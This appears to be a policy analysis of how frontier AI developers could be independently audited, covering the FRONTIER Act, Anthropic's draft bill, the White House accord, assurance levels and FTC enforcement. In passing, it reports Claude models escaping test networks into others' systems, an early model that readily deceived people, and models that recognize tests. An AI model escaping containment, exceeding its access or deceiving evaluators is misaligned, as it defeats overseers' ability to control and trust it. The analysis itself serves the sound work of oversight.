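An applicant submits a plan that covers its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep those methods up to date, and how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them. The plan also lists the qualifications of its assessors and any subcontractors. Few organizations can test for every danger, so a cybersecurity firm could bring in biologists as subcontractors, but it would remain responsible for their work.

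The Under Secretary can license an applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. No applicant could meet the second condition if it were read literally, because an assessor cannot install the safeguards it recommends.

Independence will also be difficult. An IVO's main customers would be a few AI companies, each of which chooses its own IVO. An IVO with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income from this work if one left. The bill forbids compliance auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, but has no such clause for IVOs. It leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules, which must at least require IVOs to report their funding sources and review the independence of their own staff. Those rules could also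 limit how long an IVO may serve one developer, or what share of its income may come from one client. Without such limits, licensing would not remove the pressure that the auditee-pays model puts on assessors.

### Losing a license

The Under Secretary must revoke a license after finding that:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
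- a change has compromised its independence from the industry;
- models it verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete; or
- it broke its duties under Section 5 of the bill.

An IVO keeps its license after a model it verified turns out to be too dangerous if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened because the developer did not make them. Suppose an IVO reports that a model gives too much help with pathogens and recommends blocking certain questions. The developer refuses, and somebody later uses the model to make a toxin. The IVO would keep its license. It could lose its license if it had recommended only an inadequate correction, such as a warning message.

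This defense gives assessors a reason to report bad news, which the factory auditors in Gujarat lacked under the old system. It could also encourage an IVO to protect itself by listing so many possible weaknesses that the serious ones are hard to find. The bill limits this a little by also requiring the IVO to give a signed opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate.

The harder problem is knowing when a verified model has failed. Neither a disaster nor years without one would prove whether the assessor judged the odds correctly, since unlikely things happen. The Under Secretary would therefore probably find it easier to revoke a license over a skipped test than over a wrong judgment.

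The bill sets no fine for IVOs, even for knowingly misrepresenting their findings. Revoking a license may be too severe a penalty to use if only two or three IVOs exist and developers need them. The bill requires revocation after any of the listed findings, but an official who wants to avoid revoking a license can delay making the finding. The licensing rules can require an IVO to correct its work in some circumstances, and the Under Secretary would need that option for ordinary mistakes.

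### What an assessment leads to

Very large developers would need an IVO starting one year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its license. If that license came in early 2028, the duty would begin in early 2029. Developers would therefore avoid the queue that medical device makers faced, but if nobody qualified for a license, the assessments would never start. The bill also does not require an assessment before each release, so a slow IVO could not hold up a new model.

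The developer must give its IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models it uses only internally. The developer may impose security rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in the report. The developer and the IVO must both keep the full report and supporting material for at least five years, so an inspector could check the work later.

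The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft that officials never see. If a report arrives on March 1, the developer has until March 15 to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations. The IVO then has a week to give its opinion of that response. By March 31, the developer must send the government a summary that includes the IVO's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report. Federal officials can read the full report on request, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that seem too broad.

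If an IVO learns that an earlier conclusion no longer holds, for instance because a model has gained a new ability, it must report this within seven days rather than wait for the next regular report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including one that repeats an earlier test to check the result. A second IVO could do this work, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But the bill does not require such checks, and an IVO that never expects one has less reason to be careful.

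Section 5 lets a developer openly refuse to carry out the IVO's recommendations without being fined for the refusal alone, but the developer must explain itself to the government, and the IVO will state in its opinion that the developer's safeguards are inadequate. Developers can be fined up to $1 million a day for other failures, such as denying access, missing a deadline or misleading the government about their response. For a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion, a full year of fines at that rate would be 0.7 percent of revenue, far more than Illinois could normally impose.

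If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, first for up to 45 days and then, after a fuller process, for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that disobeys can be fined up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully disobey can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely enough to include any "present" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A Secretary who read this literally could suspend a model without evidence that a disaster was close.

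The bill would probably cost very large developers little relative to their budgets. Each has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. An IVO team that cost $10 million a year would add 0.3 percent to that. Engineers' time and the risk of leaks could matter more to them than the IVO's fee.

### The trade with the states

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

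In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) interprets the bill as overriding the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though a court might read "new" as exempting laws already in force. If Hashim is right, Illinois could lose its audits before the first one takes place. Some developers would then face no audits, because a company with $600 million in yearly revenue but less than $1 billion in AI spending over three years falls under the Illinois law but not the federal one.

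The ban on state laws has no starting date of its own, so it would probably apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. During that year, California could not enforce its framework rules and no federal rule would replace them. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying the ban until the federal duties begin.

In return, a state attorney general who opts in would receive the IVOs' reports and incident reports and could sue developers for the federal fines, unless the US attorney general sued first. Illinois's own law gives it no right to see unredacted audit reports, so the Act could help the state enforce safety rules, although it would lose the power to write them.

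The FRONTIER Act's ban never expires, but it is narrower than the one in the June draft. That draft would have overridden, for three years, all state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Where the idea came from

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the underlying theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. They proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government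 would revoke the license of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

This would work well for self-driving cars, for example. A government could set a maximum of one serious crash per 10 million miles, count the crashes, and let each private regulator decide how to test the software. But a government can't measure catastrophic risk this way, so it would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which is the kind of detailed work the theory was meant to help it avoid.

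California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. California passed it in 2026 as a law about developing standards for IVOs. A New York Senate bill, S10373, also takes up private verification. The FRONTIER Act would restrict both states' power to require such verification for catastrophic risk.

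### Competition, capture and lawsuits

Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Private assessors can offer specialists higher salaries than a government agency can, and they can change a test in a week without a formal rulemaking. If three IVOs use different methods on similar models, officials can learn which method finds the most problems. These are good reasons to have several assessors compete on skill, but they don't justify letting developers choose their own assessors.

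The license keeps out the worst assessors, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed one. Extra assessments by a second IVO are the bill's best protection against this. They would be more effective if the Under Secretary had to order some at random every year.

Capture could also come through hiring or through the government. Former employees of developers will probably fill many jobs at IVOs, and some will hope to go back. The bill gives the Under Secretary no fixed term or independent board, and a Secretary who dislikes strict assessments could appoint somebody who licenses lenient firms. The recent cuts at the PCAOB show that an inspector can lose much of its strength without any change in the law. Under the bill, the GAO would still provide some outside scrutiny by reporting every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

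The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits. If a model contributes to a catastrophe, victims cannot sue the licensed IVO that assessed it unless willful misconduct by the IVO caused a death or serious injury. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that carelessly skipped a test would be immune, as would one whose client's model caused only property damage, even $5 billion of it. Under this rule, women with faulty breast implants could hardly have won against TÜV Rheinland, because the French courts found it negligent but not complicit.

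Some protection is reasonable, because a firm with 50 employees can't pay for a catastrophe. Insurers might refuse to cover it, and specialists might then stay out of the business. But Congress could cap what a careless IVO has to pay, as German law does for auditors of company accounts, instead of removing its liability entirely. Liability of up to $50 million would still hurt a careless firm, without requiring it to insure against the destruction of a city. The bill gives developers no similar immunity, so victims could still sue the company that built the model.

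### Anthropic's draft: evaluators without a license

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft also requires outside evaluators to examine frontier developers and their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

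Registration is much weaker than a license. Hashim explains that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, predicts in Hashim's article that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Factory audits in Gujarat before the reform support his prediction, even though auditors there needed a certificate.

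The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June proposals, although Anthropic said the draft represented them. In those proposals, Anthropic suggested that governments explore licensing and assign the best evaluators to developers at random.

The two bills also differ on how to stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Anthropic's draft would make the department seek an order from a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Under the draft, the risk would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, which leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. The court would have to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the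 advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days, and courts could review the order during that time only on constitutional grounds. A government could use this power against a company it dislikes. Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved. Hashim, a critic of the draft, accepts that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted the company. The bill has some safeguards, including a hearing at the department and a rule that no other official, not even the President, may restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A better compromise would let an order take effect at once but have a court review it within about a week.

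Hashim says the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. But the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are today. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

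### Supporters and critics

OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would burden OpenAI with IVO assessments, but it would also bind its largest rivals equally and replace several state laws with one federal law, which OpenAI has long wanted.

Advocates of auditing mostly like the bill too. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date, while asking for further improvements. Bullock (2026) had argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the earlier Great American AI Act was the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses that objection with a narrower ban.

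Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the June draft. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation, which makes it harder for Republicans to support even a bill written by a Republican.

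Germer, writing for accountants, considers the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but thinks it lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep the material behind each assessment, but it does not specify what a developer must record while training and testing a model. The Under Secretary could easily add this to the minimum requirements for frameworks, for example by making developers log every safety test, including those they stopped halfway or chose not to report.

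## The White House accord and what outside assessors can see today

While Congress considers whether to license auditors, the largest developers have promised President Trump that they will hire auditors voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under its owner, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

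### One page of commitments

Trump published the accord on his social network as two pages, one of them filled with signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

- *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
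- *An internal team.* It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- *An outside auditor or evaluator.* An independent party assesses whether the controls are working.
- *A committee of the board.* Independent directors oversee the people who run the controls, receive reports from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

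Mascellino links the clause about hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

For example, a developer might use these layers when testing a new agent on a sealed network. Software blocks and records every attempt to reach the internet. The internal team tries to get past the block and reads the records, the outside auditor checks the team's work, and the directors hear about any breach. If the software, the team and the auditor each miss one breach in ten, independently of one another, only one breach in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three work from the same list of test machines and somebody left a machine off it, they will all miss a breach on that machine.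 An outside auditor who starts from the company's own inventory may therefore add very little.

The design resembles the one Congress imposed on listed companies after Enron, except that Congress made the board's audit committee hire and pay the auditor. In the accord, the companies agreed to hire the auditor themselves, which could leave the choice to the executives whose controls the auditor will judge. Directors may also be less independent than they look. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and could replace a director who sided with the auditor against him.

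The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Mascellino, it leaves open whether Congress or regulators should eventually turn the measures into law, and the companies committed to them regardless. Trump told reporters the accord was morally binding.

### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The September text contained no dates. On December 3 the administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed on some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement. The right-hand column shows what each date leaves open.

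| Deadline | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when the audit ends |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must work |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
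| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether anyone outside learns the result |

The last commitment is worded more weakly than the others. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by that date, so a company that tries but misses the date will not have broken its commitment.

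The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out, and no date for publishing a report. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an audit in 2028. News reports of the meeting don't name any auditor that a company has hired. Since the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, a company might simply name an organization that already tests its models.

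The dates are also in an awkward order, because each company hires its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. The directors who meet by January 31 to review compliance will have at most a few weeks of audit work to discuss, on standards that may be only days old. An auditor hired early could help the company write better standards, but would then be checking its own advice.

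These standards are also internal, so each of the six companies can write its own. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, and that the accord has no clear penalties for a missed deadline. Company A's auditor might test whether a model can get out of its test network, while company B's auditor checks only whether staff completed a training course on the subject. Both could report that the controls work. Illinois's yearly audits have a similar weakness, but the state at least lists ten subjects that every framework must cover.

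### Who counts as independent

Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from rules that exclude less qualified rivals, but her description matches the text of the accord.

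Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope, tests the controls and issues a favorable report. Even if every statement in the report is true, the firm has judged its own design, and a customer might take a finding about two controls as approval of the whole system. European platforms could not hire such a firm for their yearly audits, because the Digital Services Act bars auditors who sold them related advice in the previous 12 months. The accord does not bar any of the six companies from hiring such a firm.

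She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of business relationships before the work starts, published methods and an independent review of the assessors' work. She also thinks an assessor needs both technical experts, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and evidence. Neither group can do the job alone, because an accountant may not realize that a model can pass a test by recognizing it, and a machine learning researcher may not think to check whether a log is complete.

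Three days later, another auditor made much the same request in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). It calls for rules for auditors under the accord because they would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. The argument is self-interested, but it also matches what happened to the factory auditors in Gujarat, where a careful audit cost more than clients were paying.

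Of these proposals, disclosure would be the easiest to add. Before January 31, the task force could ask each company to publish its auditor's name, the scope of the work, the fee and any other business it does with the auditor. Disclosure would not improve a weak auditor, but customers and journalists could compare the six short documents and see which company had commissioned the least extensive audit.

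### The case for self-policing

The administration deliberately left these questions to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino reports that Trump said AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

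One advantage of this approach is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, each will have an auditor 93 days after signing. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, and if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, officials would then have 180 days just to write the licensing rules. A voluntary accord can also change quickly if a requirement turns out to be useless. And the companies know better than any official where their controls are weak, since they disclosed the testing incidents that led to the clause on hacking.

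The approach is weaker when safety costs a company money. If an auditor finds a serious fault a week before a big release, the developer can delay and lose customers to a rival, or decide that the fault is not serious. Under the accord, the company makes that decision alone, and the public may never hear of it. A company that does the right thing also has no assurance that the other five will.

The government has some informal influence. In October the task force began work and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term and so knows how regulators supervise auditors. But companies cannot tell in advance what an official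 will tolerate, and such a warning may frighten those that have annoyed the White House more than those that have endangered the public.

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already plan a standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

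The body is reportedly modeled on FINRA, the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. It is effective largely because the law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker it expels loses its business, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews its rules and penalties. Without government oversight, the new body would lack FINRA's main source of power, since an AI developer could leave and keep selling its models.

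Faisal reports that, for now, the companies and the task force will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023. The Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments treated them as a supplement to a developer's own tests. An outsider can confirm a result, improve a method, or supply expertise that the developer lacks, such as knowledge of pathogens. This is a sensible account of how outsiders can help a developer that wants to know the truth, but it is less useful for deciding how to check one that doesn't, because the developer decides when it needs help.

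### Four levels of assurance

Even if all six companies hire honest and competent auditors, what those auditors can establish depends on what they get to see. Brundage and colleagues devised AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how audits differ in this respect. From AAL-1 to AAL-4, auditors get more access, take less on the company's word and examine more of the company.

The accord makes some claims important, such as "In the past year, none of our models entered an outside system without permission during a test."

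At AAL-1, the auditor examines specific AI systems for a limited time. She has some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company tells her. For example, she might spend three weeks trying to make the current model break out of the test network, and read the company's list of past incidents. She could then report that the model did not break out in her tests and that the list contains no breach. If the company missed a breach, she would probably miss it too. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best that current practice achieves.

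At AAL-2, she gets deeper access, tests the company's statements against other evidence and considers the organization as a whole. She might draw test runs at random from the raw logs and look for breaches herself, rather than accept the company's list of incidents. She could ask engineers in private whether they had seen any. She would also look at how managers handled earlier incidents, since a company that punishes people for reporting problems will have fewer incidents on its list.

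Even this has limits, which a little arithmetic makes clear. If a share *p* of all test runs involved a breach, the chance that a random sample of *n* runs contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of runs contain a breach, a random sample of 200 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one. If only one run in 10,000 does, the chance falls to 2 percent. Random checks are therefore a good way to expose common faults, like the false readings in Gujarat, but they are poor at finding the rare events that matter most in AI safety. To find those, an auditor needs software that searches every log, or a good idea of where to look.

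The two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are meant to work even if the company deliberately hides evidence. For instance, an auditor might get network records directly from the cloud provider, so a developer that deleted its own log would still be caught. At AAL-4, verification would be continuous and would have to withstand a determined attempt at deception. It would be reliable enough for governments that distrust each other to base a treaty on it. Brundage and colleagues do not think either level is feasible yet, because the necessary technology and organizations are missing.

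They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. That seems about right for the accord's signatories. An AAL-1 audit could establish whether the controls exist and passed some tests, but the accord is about whether the controls *work*, and a company's own account of its failures is poor evidence for that. But the accord does not mention any level, so a company could satisfy it with an audit that falls short of AAL-1.

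Neither level would show that a model is safe. An AAL-2 auditor could find that every control worked as the company intended, but the company could still have failed to foresee how its next model would cause harm.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's October 2026 study of AI research at Anthropic shows what a well-regarded outsider can obtain today. The study probably belongs at AAL-1, though some of METR's access was closer to AAL-2. METR answered one question about one company over a limited period, and only Anthropic could supply much of the evidence. The study did not set out to judge whether Anthropic's safety controls work, so it would not meet the accord's third commitment. Readers cannot place it more exactly because Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence, which would show how deeply METR was able to look.

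METR had two protections that the accord does not guarantee. It had the right to tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. Under the accord, the company will pay its auditors.

Many other outside tests reach the public only through a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, and the developer decides how much of the outsider's work to include. Some developers publish unwelcome results. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived people so readily. This reflects well on Anthropic, but readers cannot know which findings other companies have left out of their system cards.

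The accord's auditors will report to a committee of the board. This is better than reporting to the team that built the model, and it may be enough to get faults fixed, but it gives outsiders no information. Without revealing how to build a model, each company could publish a one-page statement written by its auditor. The statement would give the audit's scope and conclusion, list any access the auditor was refused, and include the kind of assurance about redactions that METR gives.

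### How long a finding lasts

The Claude Opus 4 case also shows why findings go out of date. Apollo tested an early version, and Anthropic kept training the model before releasing it. Anthropic concluded, mainly from its own tests, that the problem was largely fixed in the released version. Apollo's warning no longer accurately described the product, and a favorable report on the early version wouldn't have either.

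A developer can make an audit finding obsolete without retraining the model. It can change the model's standing instructions, connect it to a new tool such as an email account, or loosen the filter that blocks dangerous requests. The testing incidents that prompted the accord's clause on hacking were dangerous partly because the models could reach the internet from the test environment. An auditor who had checked the same models on a properly sealed network would have found nothing wrong.

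A rough calculation shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. Suppose a developer makes a significant change every three weeks, and each change has a 10 percent chance of making the audit's conclusion wrong. After four changes, or about three months, the chance that the conclusion still holds is 0.9^4, or 66 percent. After 17 changes, or about a year, it is 17 percent. The real numbers will differ by company, but under almost any plausible assumptions, a yearly test of a model's behavior is out of date for much of the year. AIUC-1's quarterly tests suit this pace better.

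Findings about how a company works last longer than findings about a particular model. Suppose an auditor establishes that nobody at a company can release a model until a separate team has signed off on its safety tests, because the release software blocks it. That finding stays valid as new models come out, until somebody changes the software or gets permission to bypass it. It provides less information about any particular model than a direct test does, but the two complement each other. An auditor under the accord could examine the release process once a year and arrange for the internal team to report every significant change in between, with a new test whenever a change affects something the auditor relied on.

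The auditor would have to define "significant" in advance. If the company decides case by case, it will be tempted to call an urgent update minor.

### Inspecting secrets without taking them

Developers have good reason to guard model weights and details of dangerous capabilities, especially since audit firms may be easier to hack than developers. But an auditor can learn most of what she needs to know without taking any material away from the developer.

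An auditor never needs a copy of the weights to test a model. She can send questions to the developer's computers, as a customer does, but with the filters switched off where necessary to show what the model can do without them. She can read sensitive documents on the company's premises, on a computer with no internet connection. For users' private conversations, the company can run her search program on its own system and give her only the counts and a few examples with names removed.

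All this leaves her dependent on the company in one respect, because she cannot be sure that the files are genuine or that the model answering her is the one on sale. Cryptography helps here. A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anybody changes a single character in the file, the code changes completely, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same code. The check works in four steps:

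1. At the end of each day, the developer calculates the hash of that day's test logs.
2. It sends the hash to the auditor, who cannot reconstruct any part of the logs from it.
3. Months later, the auditor visits the company and picks a day.
4. She calculates the hash of the log that the company shows her. If it matches the one she received at the time, nobody has altered the log since.

The same method can confirm that the model she tested has the same weights as the one customers use, if she can trust the machine doing the calculation. It cannot expose a log that was false or incomplete from the start. She needs a second source to detect that, such as the cloud provider's records or an engineer willing to talk.

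These methods cost little compared with training a frontier model, and hashing is decades old. A developer that refuses its auditor access on security grounds should therefore have to explain why none of them would work. Knowledge is harder to protect than files. An auditor who has read a company's best research ideas will remember them, and may work for a rival in two years. A confidentiality agreement and a ban on joining competitors for a year or so would reduce this risk, although the ban would also shrink an already small pool of auditors.

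### When a broken promise is deception

No official can fine a company for breaking the accord itself. But American law has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that ban. Under a 1983 commission policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their choices. A company does not have to promise anything about safety, but any promise it makes to win customers must be truthful.

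How far this helps depends on the company's exact words. If a signatory advertised that an independent auditor had confirmed that its controls worked, when the auditor had only read a description of them, the commission would have a good case. The case would be even simpler if a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor. A company that missed the December deadline and kept quiet about it would be much harder to pursue, since the commission would have to show that customers were still relying on the promise from September. If a company promised to "aim" for a board meeting, little in that promise could turn out to be false.

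The commission's lawyers can also demand documents, and an audit report listing a company's failures would be among the first they requested. To avoid handing it over, developers may try having their own lawyers commission the audit so that they can claim the report is confidential, as companies often do with investigations after a data breach. They may also ask the auditor to deliver the worst findings orally. The accord could counter this by requiring a written report to the board.

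The commission's 2026 inquiries show that developers have to take it seriously. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a probe, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and change how its models are designed. The commission has not shown that either company broke the law, but it can compel companies to hand over evidence, which no auditor under the accord can do.

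Whether the FTC uses that power to enforce the accord's promises depends partly on politics. Stan reports that one of the task force's vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025. The administration has presented the accord as a success, so it might hesitate to prove that a signatory broke it.

The penalties usually come late as well. For a first deceptive statement, the commission can typically obtain an order governing the company's conduct, often for 20 years, but not a fine. If the company breaks the order, the commission can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

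Facebook's experience shows both the weakness and the strength of this method. In 2012 the company accepted an order, over misleading statements about privacy, that required an outside assessment every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Yet during that period Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million users, by Facebook's later estimate. PwC's report was falsely reassuring even though the assessments were regular, legally required and done by a well-known firm.

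In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order, and the commission rewrote the terms. Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and the outside assessor had to report to it every quarter. The assessor had to gather and test evidence itself instead of relying mainly on managers' assertions. The terms barred Facebook from misleading the assessor, whom the commission could approve or remove. They overlap heavily with the accord's third and fourth layers and fill the gaps Desai found in the accord. If the current inquiries end in settlements, the commission could write similar terms into them, and a developer that broke those terms could be fined.
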